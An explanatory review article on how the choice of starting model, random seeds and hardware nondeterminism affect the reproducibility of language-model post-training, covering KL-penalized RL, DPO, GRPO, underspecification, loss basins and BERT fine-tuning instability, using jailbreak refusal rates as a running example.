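# How the starting model affects the reproducibility of language-model post-training

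## What a starting model is and what it means to reproduce a training run

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that developers adjust in several stages of training. The first and longest stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. The later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems and declines some requests. Each stage begins from an exact set of weights, called its starting model or initialization, which usually comes from the previous stage.

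Suppose a team trains a base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, to refuse harmful requests. The finished model refuses 80% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The team publishes its data, code and settings, and a second team follows them exactly. The second team might start from its own copy of the same base model or from a different one of about the same size and quality. Should it expect to match the first model's weights, its 80% refusal rate, or the particular jailbreaks that got through?

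### What each stage starts from

Pretraining normally starts from random numbers. Developers often add further stages before they call the result a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages, including pretraining, for an open model family: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a last stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens that lets the model handle longer texts.

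Post-training usually combines three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of better and worse responses, most commonly through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO, and RL in many recipes, also penalizes the model for diverging from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the stage's starting model. In that case, the starting model determines part of the training objective as well as the initial weights.

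Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) document an unusually complete chain of starting models in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran most of the official recipe for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), beginning at mid-training. The seed in the last column is the number that fixes a run's controlled randomness.

| Stage | Starting model | Training data | Seed |
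|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Pretraining checkpoint at step 1,907,359 | About 50 billion tokens | 42 |
| SFT | End of mid-training | 861,812 examples | 1 |
| DPO | Final SFT model | 371,767 response pairs | 111 |
| First RL stage | Final DPO model | 29,689 prompts | 1 |
| Second RL stage | Final model of the first RL stage | 7,499 prompts | 1 |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. For mid-training, Banaei and colleagues also loaded the optimizer's state, which is the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. An exact rerun of that stage therefore requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights.

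The order of the stages differs between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2 7B as going through SFT, DPO and then RL, and Apertus 1.5 8B as going through SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage. So DPO starts from the SFT model in OLMo 2, but from a model that has already had RL in Apertus.

Training can also branch, so models that share a base model may not share a starting model. Olmo 3's "RL-Zero" models go straight from the base model to RL, with no SFT. The "Think" models, which write out their reasoning, start SFT from the base model. The conversational "Instruct" models descend from the same base model, but their SFT starts from the Think SFT model because Ettinger and colleagues found that this improved the result.

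A starting model may also be an average of several training runs, or the best of them. The final Think SFT model is a weighted average of two checkpoints that the Olmo team trained at different learning rates. *Tülu 3* (2024), which describes a widely used open post-training recipe, reports that SFT scores varied noticeably across seeds and that the developers kept the best single run at each model size. A second team that trains with only one seed should probably expect to score a little lower than a starting model selected this way, even if it does everything right.

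### Base, instruction-tuned and safety-trained models

A base model continues text. An instruction-tuned model has learned to treat its input as a request and answer it. A safety-trained model has also learned from examples which requests to refuse. Instruction tuning and safety training often happen in the same stage. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) note in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that Tülu 3's safety data enters during SFT, mixed with the other training data. The difference still matters for anyone who fine-tunes further, because later training has to teach a base model to refuse but can also erode the refusals a safety-trained model has already learned.

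All three are used in practice as starting points. Chang and colleagues start from base models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, review studies that start from chat models with prior safety training, such as Llama-2-Chat, and fine-tune them on ordinary instruction data. Many possible starting models are available. *Coopshift* (2026) uses 21 released checkpoints, with a base, an SFT and an aligned model from each of seven lineages.

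However, a model's name often doesn't identify which weights someone used. Fraser and colleagues describe their two open starting models as instruction-tuned, but the repositories they link to, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, have the names of base models. This ambiguity makes the results harder to interpret as well as to reproduce. If a starting model never had safety training, a rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning can hardly be due to losing that training.

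InternLM2's starting model is also easy to misidentify. Its developers released both a "base" 7B model and a plain 7B model with additional pretraining, and *Coopshift* had to consult the SFT model's documentation to establish that it was trained from the "base" model. For OLMo 2 1B, Banaei and colleagues found that the default download matches neither the end of pretraining nor the end of any of AI2's three mid-training runs. AI2's own logged SFT run began from a checkpoint that is not public. Identifying a starting model properly requires giving its repository, branch and step.

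### Where two runs can come apart

Going from the earliest stage to the latest, six things can differ between the first team's result and the second's.

- The pretraining data: which sources the developers chose, how they filtered them and in what proportions they mixed them.
- The pretraining run. Two runs on the same data still differ in their initial random weights and in the order of the text. In the models that Chang and colleagues study, one pretraining seed sets both.
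- The checkpoint. Someone can stop a run early or late, or change what the model reads last. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares branches that differ only in their final window of pretraining data, and finds that identical later training erodes their refusals by different amounts.
- The post-training seed, which may control the order of the examples, the initial values of any newly added weights, and the responses that the model samples during RL.
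- Hardware and software, which can change the arithmetic slightly even when every seed is the same.
- Evaluation noise, the spread in scores when someone tests the same finished model again.

What a seed controls varies between experiments, so "we used five seeds" can mean several things. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the post-training seed sets only the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model and training small added matrices (an adapter). The seed in that paper sets both the adapter's initial values and the data order. In RL, the seed also affects which responses the model samples, and because the model learns from those responses, a different seed in effect changes the training data.

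The spread across seeds also reflects only the stages that were repeated. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three seeds of its last training stage, all from one shared initialization, and states that the statistics are conditional on that initialization and do not measure variation in the full pipeline. Similarly, five DPO runs from one SFT model can agree closely without showing what would happen with another SFT model.

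Training noise and evaluation noise need to be measured separately. Fraser and colleagues first isolated evaluation noise by testing one fine-tuned model five times with random sampling of its answers switched on. They then fine-tuned five models that differed only in their seed and tested them with sampling switched off (temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token), so they could attribute the remaining differences to training. With sampling on, the two kinds of noise compound.

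The recipe used in training can also differ from its published description, so a second team that follows the description exactly may not repeat the original run. When Banaei and colleagues reran the training of OLMo 2 1B, they found that the mid-training configuration set one loss coefficient to 0.00001, but the training code never passed that value on and used its default of 0.0001 instead. For the RL stages, the names of AI2's experiments contain learning rates that differ from the one in its published commands.

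### Why the same seed does not give the same model

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software version and how much work the GPU is doing at once.

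Even with a finished model, two teams using identical weights can record different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this happens because the batch size varies with the number of other users on the server, and a different batch size changes the order of addition. People often blame parallel cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that this is not the cause when a model answers a prompt, since the calculation repeats exactly if the whole batch of requests is the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also cites tests in which changes of GPU type, GPU count and batch size altered a model's answers at temperature zero.

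In training, the unpredictable order in which cores finish does affect the result, because a common way of computing the updates for attention layers lets each core add its share whenever it finishes. Every update builds on the last one, so tiny differences can grow. Chang and colleagues tested how much this matters by pretraining a model twice more from its original seed, with bit-identical initial weights and the same data order. They found that fixing the seed is not enough to recover the same starting model. Each rerun gave a new model, whose jailbreak failures resembled the original's only slightly more than those of a run from a fresh seed did.

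Engineers can remove this variation by making training deterministic, which *DASH* (2026) describes as increasingly standard in industry, though it can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. The guarantee of identical results tends to be narrow. In PyTorch, the most common training library, it covers one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *OPEN-1B* (2026) offers the broadest guarantee, with a pretraining run that anyone can repeat bit for bit on several kinds of processor, but its core matrix multiplications run several times slower than the usual ones.

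### Three standards of reproduction

According to *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), the Association for Computing Machinery uses "repeatability" when the same team repeats an experiment with the same setup, "reproducibility" when a different team uses the same setup, and "replicability" when both the team and the setup differ. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) divides replicability into direct replication, which varies the implementation but keeps the experimental design, and conceptual replication, which tests the same hypothesis in a new way. These terms describe who repeats the experiment and what they change, but not how closely the results have to agree. For a language model, there are at least three reasonable answers to that question.

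Take two models and ten harmful prompts. The data are invented.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 2 | Refuses | Complies |
| 3 | Complies | Refuses |
| 4 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 6 | Refuses | Complies |
| 7 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 8 | Complies | Refuses |
| 9 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 10 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Refusals | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

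The strictest standard requires every weight in model B to equal the corresponding weight in model A. The differences in the table rule this out, unless they come from evaluation noise. An auditor needs this standard to verify that a released model came from the stated data and code, and *OPEN-1B* aims to meet it. In practice, the second team can hope to meet it only by starting from an identical copy of the starting model and using the same data order and deterministic software.

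The loosest standard is the same average score, which the two models meet because both average 80%. Most benchmark tables report this average, and it suits a claim about a recipe's general effect, such as "this training brings refusals up to about 80%".

A standard between these two is that the models behave the same way on each prompt. Model A fails to refuse prompts 3 and 8, and model B fails to refuse prompts 2 and 6. They therefore agree on six of the ten prompts, the lowest agreement possible for two models that each refuse eight. Two models that each refused at random 80% of the time would agree on 6.8 prompts on average. An attacker who found the two prompts that work on model A could not use them on model B, and a developer who fixed those two failures would not have fixed any of model B's.

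Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, make the same distinction between "macro" agreement in average scores and "micro" agreement on individual items. They measure micro agreement by consistency, the share of items on which two models give the same answer. In the table, consistency is 0.6. Their experiments used RoBERTa-large, an older model that sorts text into categories, so their measure is more likely than their results to apply to chat models.

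One answer per prompt is too crude for this comparison, because a model that refuses prompt 3 half of the time may refuse it in one test and answer it in the next. Chang and colleagues therefore sample 20 responses to each prompt, compute the share that are not refusals, and correlate these rates across all prompts for each pair of models. Sampling noise would still keep the correlation between two identical models below 1. To correct for this, they divide the observed correlation *r* by √(ρ_A ρ_B), where each ρ measures how closely the rates from one half of a model's samples agree with the rates from the other half.

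Two models with identical weights behave the same on every prompt, apart from evaluation noise, and so have the same average. But models with the same average can behave differently on individual prompts, and models that behave the same on every prompt can have different weights. If the second team starts from a different base model and also measures 80%, it has reproduced the first team's average, but it still has to test whether the first team's successful jailbreaks work on the new model.

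## Theory: why the end of training depends on its start

A second team that follows the first team's recipe exactly but starts from another base model has four theoretical reasons to expect a different result. First, many recipes penalize the model for moving away from its starting model. Second, reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model sometimes gives. Third, many different models usually fit the fine-tuning data equally well, and training tends to find one close to where it began. Fourth, runs from the same pretrained model often settle in the same region of possible weights, so they resemble each other more than they resemble runs from another start.

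### The penalty for leaving the reference model

RL for alignment usually maximizes a reward minus a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the new model gives response y, p_ref(y) the reference model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward. The objective, averaged over the new model's own responses, is

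average of r(y) − β × average of log[p(y) / p_ref(y)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method on the exact solution to this problem:

p_opt(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log[p_opt(y) / p_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

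β log Z − β × average of log[p(y) / p_opt(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The average in the second term is the KL divergence from p_opt, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p_opt. So p_opt is the only optimum, and the reference probabilities are a factor in its formula.

Z cancels when we compare two responses. The odds of one against the other after training equal their odds in the reference model times exp(reward gap/β). Suppose one starting model gives a bad response to some prompt with probability 1%, and another gives it with probability 10%. If every other response earns 2 more units of reward and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of the bad response by e⁻², or about 0.135, in both models.

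| | Start A | Start B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bad response before training | 1% | 10% |
| Odds before | 0.0101 | 0.111 |
| Odds after | 0.00137 | 0.0150 |
| Probability after | 0.14% | 1.5% |

Start B's odds of giving the bad response are 11 times start A's, both before and after training. Training makes both models much safer, but someone who keeps resampling would still get the bad response after about 730 tries on average from start A and about 70 from start B.

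How much this matters depends on β. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e⁻²⁰, and both probabilities fall below one in a billion. They still differ by a factor of 11, though they are too small for anyone to measure the difference. But when two responses earn the same reward, the trained model keeps exactly the reference model's odds between them, whatever the value of β. If the reward doesn't distinguish a curt refusal from a helpful one, for example, the starting model determines the ratio of one to the other.

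DPO uses the same solution without a separate reward model. It assumes that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Rafailov and colleagues substitute the expression for r(y) above, β log Z cancels, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log[p(y_w) / p_ref(y_w)] − β log[p(y_l) / p_ref(y_l)] )

The reference model appears in both denominators. At the first step the model being trained is the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair, even if the starting model strongly favours one of the responses. DPO therefore rewards a change in the odds rather than a particular final preference. If training multiplies the odds of the better response by 5, a model that started with even odds ends up favouring the better response 5 to 1. A model that started out favouring the worse response 9 to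 1 still favours the worse response 9 to 5, and its loss is the same.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, observed this in real models. Before DPO, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B gave the better response the higher probability in 43.5% of held-out pairs. After DPO with the common setting of β = 0.1, it did so in only 49.5%, although training had raised the better response's probability relative to the worse one's in 71.8%. Developers can loosen the tie to the starting model by lowering β, but lowering it too far made these models worse. At β = 0.005, the 49.5% rose to 70.4%, but the model scored 12.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, against 16.3 at β = 0.01. A second model, Tulu 2 7B, degenerated at β = 0.005.

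The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum and that a model can adjust each response to each prompt separately. Real runs stop earlier, and one set of weights produces every response. The formula also takes the reward as given, but in the standard pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reward depends on the SFT model. People compare responses sampled from that model, and the reward model often starts from its weights. A team that reran the whole pipeline from a different starting model would probably get a different reward as well as a different reference model.

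Some recipes change or drop the reference. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies long RL runs that periodically reset the reference to a newer copy of the model. If each phase reached its optimum, the odds of the bad response would shrink by the same factor each time, but the ratio between starts A and B would still be 11. *DAPO* (2025), an open RL recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL penalty because a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its initial behaviour anyway. The formula then no longer applies, but the start still affects which responses are available for RL to learn from.

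### Reinforcement learning needs something to reward

Suppose an RL run samples 80,000 responses to prompts where a certain desirable behaviour is possible. If one starting model produces the behaviour with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.000001, it will appear about 80 times in the first model's run and has a 92% chance of never appearing in the second's. A test of 200 responses from each model would probably miss it in both, so the models can look identical before training even though RL will have examples to reinforce in one and probably none in the other.

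The grouping comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used RL method. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one response in a group of 8 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful response gets an advantage of about 2.6, and the others get −0.38 each.

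If all eight responses fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that in safety training, when every response to a prompt is equally unsafe, only the KL term acts on that prompt, which pulls the model back towards the reference. GRPO can teach a starting model that refuses a harmful prompt 1% of the time to refuse it more often, but training on that prompt can't directly teach refusal to a model that never refuses it.

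*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of 800 logged groups of four responses to grade-school mathematics problems gave no signal. The figure would be 12.5% if the model had an even chance of solving every problem, but a typical model solves many problems almost always or almost never. In the same paper, doubling the group size raised final accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%, so the amount of sampling can matter a great deal even when the starting model stays the same.

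*DAPO* discards groups in which every response succeeds or every response fails, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This makes better use of each batch, but it doesn't help with prompts the model never solves. The usual limit on how much a probability may rise in one update also holds back rare behaviours. With the default limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 has no effective limit. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% for this reason.

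*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) suggests that a better algorithm can only partly avoid the problem. It defines a coverage coefficient, which is roughly how much more likely the best responses are under the optimal model than under the base model. In the setting it studies, an algorithm that learns from a reasonable amount of reward data must draw more samples as this coefficient grows, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty. The only alternative in its hard case is a brute-force search over possible models, which takes exponential time.

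A poor starting model can also lead RL to the wrong answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove this with a small example in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the model writes two more digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt but "2, 2" only after prompt 1, so always writing 1 earns full reward and always writing 2 earns half.

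Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it needs another 2 and the right prompt, with probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 is the better choice only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3. Above that threshold, training steadily raises p until the reward reaches 1. Below it, training steadily lowers p, and the reward gets stuck at 1/2. Two nearly identical starts, p = 0.32 and p = 0.35, therefore end with rewards of 1/2 and 1. At the KL-penalized optimum, by contrast, the ratio between two starts' odds never grows.

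Barzilai and colleagues assume very large batches and no KL penalty, and a real model chooses among far more than two digits. Measurements on real models still suggest that the starting model limits RL, but less strictly than in the theory. Wu and colleagues compared six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after RL, with thousands of attempts per question on most tests. The starting models also solved at least 98% of the questions that the trained models solved. After training, one model solved 48 new questions but failed 175 that it had solved before. RL still made the models much more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, although the starting and trained models both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts.

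The limit applies to learning from the model's own samples, so another kind of training can exceed it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran RL. They repeated this for three rounds. On average, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. An SFT stage before RL may therefore make the result depend less on the base model but more on the teacher.

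Sampling rates alone don't determine the result. Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after training with plain GRPO and 50% after training with *DAPO*. A behaviour that never appears in the samples may also become more common, because reinforcing one response changes weights that also produce others. The 48 newly solved questions may be examples of this.

### What the fine-tuning data leave open

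The starting model can affect the result even in SFT, which has no KL penalty or sampling, because the data don't determine a single model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

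A made-up example with two weights shows how the starting model determines which solution training reaches. Suppose a model computes a refusal score by adding w₁ if a request is harmful and w₂ if it is rude. Every harmful request in the safety data is also rude, and the target score for these requests is 1, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit them. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its starting value.

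| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Score on the training data before | Final weights | Score on the training data after | Score on a polite harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The three models agree on the training data before and after training, but one has learned to refuse harmful requests, one has learned to refuse rude requests, and one is in between. A polite harmful request reveals this difference, as would a rude but harmless one. The difference was already present before training.

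A language model is far more complicated, but for small changes to its weights it behaves in a similar way. Write θ₀ for the starting weights, θ for the final ones and f for any output of interest, such as the model's score for refusing prompt x. Barzilai and colleagues use the standard first-order expansion, which earlier work found to be accurate for fine-tuning with a small learning rate:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

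The starting model determines both the first term, which is the model's output on x before fine-tuning, and the gradient ∇f_θ₀(x), which describes how sensitive that output is to each weight. If the model takes a small training step on another prompt x′, its output on x changes in proportion to ∇f_θ₀(x) · ∇f_θ₀(x′). The starting model therefore also determines how much training on one prompt changes the output on another. Two starting models with the same refusal rate can have quite different gradients, so training on identical safety data may make one of them resist a jailbreak that still works on the other.

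D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and confirmed that these scored about the same on ordinary held-out data. On stress tests with unusual or deliberately altered inputs, the models' results varied more widely. This variation distinguishes underspecification from bad data, which alone should make every model fail in the same way.

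None of those systems was a chat assistant, but safety training seems likely to have the same problem, because a few hundred thousand examples can't cover every way of phrasing a harmful request. We can't use the theory to predict which prompts two models will disagree on, or how often they will disagree. But adding one polite harmful request to the invented data would force w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 from any start, so more varied safety data should make the choice of starting model matter less, at least for the kinds of prompts that the new data cover.

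### Loss basins

The expansion holds only near the starting weights, and a full training run may move the weights outside that range. Researchers describe where training can end up by picturing the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) as the height of a landscape over all possible weights. Training moves downhill into a low region called a basin.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) devised a test for whether two runs end in the same basin. They trained two copies of a network with different random data orders, then blended the final weights W₁ and W₂ into αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for values of α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest error along the line from W₁ to W₂, minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero (they allowed up to 2 percentage points), the two networks are "linearly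 mode connected", and researchers usually take them to share a basin.

Frankle and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers. When they copied the networks at random initialization, all but the smallest failed, and the blended networks did no better than random guessing. When they trained for a while before copying, the barrier disappeared. This took 3% of the training run for the small ResNet-20 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Randomness in the data order therefore determines the basin early in training and has little influence on it later.

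Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how small a difference can make training runs diverge. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both with identical data order and deterministic arithmetic. At initialization, changing a single weight produced a large barrier between the two final networks. The same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, a tenth of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Rearranging the neurons of one network to match the other didn't remove the barriers, so the two had probably learned different functions. This sensitivity helps explain how Chang and colleagues' pretraining reruns could diverge with the same seed.

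A pretrained model is long past this early phase. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, and they cite a 2020 result by Neyshabur and colleagues that fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model generally end in the same basin. Averaging two networks works only if no loss barrier lies between them, so developers rely on this shared basin when they average fine-tuned models, as the Olmo team did for its Think SFT model.

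The stability of fine-tuning can, however, make results look more reproducible than they are. Runs that share a starting model end up alike partly because they all inherit the same random outcome of pretraining. Suppose that refusal rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across fine-tuning seeds, and that their averages have a standard deviation of 5 points across starting models. If the two sources are independent, the total standard deviation is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1 points. A team that runs five seeds from one start would miss the variation across starting models, which is most of the total. These numbers are invented, and the real ones can't be derived from basin theory.

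Kwok and colleagues report a 2023 finding by Juneja and colleagues that fine-tuned language models sometimes end in different basins even from a shared start. Models in the same basin can also behave differently. The barrier measures average loss, and linearly connected networks can still give different answers to individual inputs, so a zero barrier doesn't show that the same jailbreaks work on both.

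### The debate over path dependence

Alignment researchers have debated these questions since at least 2022 under the name of path dependence, meaning that a model's final behaviour depends on the order and details of training as well as on the data and the objective. If path dependence is strong, a test halfway through training gives some information about the finished model, and an early intervention can have lasting effects, but two laboratories with nearly the same recipe may get models with different values. If it is weak, laboratories can expect similar results from similar recipes, but later training may undo an early intervention or make an early test result outdated.

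Those who expect weak path dependence point out that large training runs replicate well by ordinary measures. They also note that language models of many sizes develop "induction heads", components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, at around the same point in training. Others reply that changing the seed can noticeably change the results of fine-tuning, and can change the results of RL even more. In RL, a chance association in early samples, say between correct answers and British spelling, could reinforce itself.

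Path dependence is easier to prove than to rule out. One clear difference between two runs shows that it exists, but ruling it out would require showing that two models behave alike on practically every input, and similar loss curves are far from enough to show this. The most reasonable position is probably that some training processes are path-dependent and others aren't, and that developers may be able to choose which kind they use.

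One proposal is that the length of pretraining predicts whether fine-tuning is path-dependent. Fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, often end in different basins, while those of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, do not. Perhaps a model that has nearly finished learning sits deep in one basin, so fine-tuning has a single obvious set of features to build on. Large language models typically see most of their data only about once and stop training well before that point, so if this explanation is right, their fine-tuning should be path-dependent.

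Kwok and colleagues' results count against the simple version of this argument. They took checkpoints of one BERT-style model after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps and fine-tuned each on several language tasks. Stability didn't consistently improve with longer pretraining, and on two of the tasks the final checkpoint had the largest barriers. They also found that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable in OLMo, a model with billions of parameters. These results seem to be better evidence than comparing BERT with RoBERTa, which differ in more than the length of training. Kwok and colleagues suggest that a heavily pretrained model may become brittle, but they haven't established the cause.

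The debate also tends to conflate sensitivity to randomness during a training stage with sensitivity to the model the stage started from, which are separate in theory. The KL-penalized objective has one optimum for each reference model. A run that reached this optimum would produce the same result whatever its seed, but that result would still depend on the starting model's probabilities.

### When training erases the start

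The starting weights sometimes stop mattering as training continues, but their effect can also persist. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) trained small image classifiers from random weights at 25 scales and measured how much final accuracy depended on the scale. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from about 85% to about 59%, although every network fit its training data almost perfectly. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) left the gap essentially unchanged.

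Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the gap from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3. A standard, well-tuned recipe reduced it to zero and gave the best accuracy, 94.2%. That recipe combined a higher learning rate, momentum, altered copies of the images and weight decay (a steady shrinking of all the weights).

Das and colleagues explain the difference with a model that has only two weights, a and b, and predicts abx. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes a² − b². If the correct product ab is 1, one run may end at a = b = 1 and another at a = 2, b = ½ only because they started from different weights, and further training won't bring them together. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² exponentially, and Adam's uneven steps don't preserve it. How long the starting weights continue to influence the result therefore depends less on the number of epochs than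 on the sum of the learning rates over all steps for Adam, or that sum times the decay strength for weight decay.

Measured by the sum of the learning rates over all updates, post-training leaves little time for the starting model's influence to fade. In Das and colleagues' Adam runs with batches of 128 images, the learning rates add up to nearly 50. At *DAPO*'s learning rate of one millionth, 10,000 updates add up to 0.01. The comparison is only a rough guide, because Das and colleagues studied image classifiers and varied only the size of the random initial weights, not what a pretrained model had already learned. They also measured average accuracy, and networks with the same average accuracy can still make different mistakes.

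Developers wouldn't want post-training to erase everything, since they start from a pretrained model for its knowledge. If the recipe includes a KL penalty against a fixed reference model, we can't expect longer training to remove the starting model's influence, because it brings the model closer to an optimum that depends on the reference model's probabilities.

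## Repeating fine-tuning from the same starting model

If two teams follow the same recipe from different base models, the refusal rates of their finished models might differ by 5 percentage points. Either team might also get a 5-point gap by running the recipe twice from the same base model, so the difference may not come from the starting models. To measure this variation, researchers repeat the training with the same starting model, data and settings, changing only the random seed. The spread of the results is the training noise. A difference between models trained from different starting points is evidence that the starting model matters only if it is clearly larger than this spread.

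### When BERT fine-tuning failed outright

Researchers first ran into serious training noise when fine-tuning BERT to classify text. BERT's developers found the larger version unstable on small datasets, so they repeated fine-tuning several times and kept the best run. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues repeated such runs many times and found very large differences in accuracy. Some runs failed outright, producing models that did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

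In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested the two usual explanations for why some fine-tuning runs fail when only the random seed changes. These are that the dataset is too small and that BERT forgets its pretraining. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each, trained with 25 seeds, and saw many more failures than with the full datasets. The failures almost disappeared when they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken. The failed models had forgotten some of their pretraining, but they had also never learned the new task, and their training loss had barely changed.

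The failures were caused by optimization. In a failed run, the gradients in the lower layers shrank to almost nothing, so most of the network stopped changing. The standard recipe had left out a correction in the Adam optimizer that lowers the learning rate early in training. With the usual settings, this correction multiplies the learning rate at step t by √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ), which is about 0.32 at the first step and 0.15 at the tenth, and then rises towards 1. Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of 3. The table gives the mean score over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

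| Task | Standard recipe | Revised recipe |
|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The average run under the standard recipe scored below 53% on RTE, the score from always guessing the most common answer. Every run in the table began from the same pretrained model, so most of the original spread on CoLA came from a flaw in the recipe. A team comparing two starting models with one run each under the standard recipe could easily have mistaken a failed run for a bad starting model.

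The revised recipe didn't remove all the variation. Models that fitted the training data almost perfectly still differed noticeably on held-out examples, as D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification predicts. Mosbach and colleagues also found a loss barrier between failed and successful runs, so they had ended in different basins.

### Equal accuracy can hide different answers

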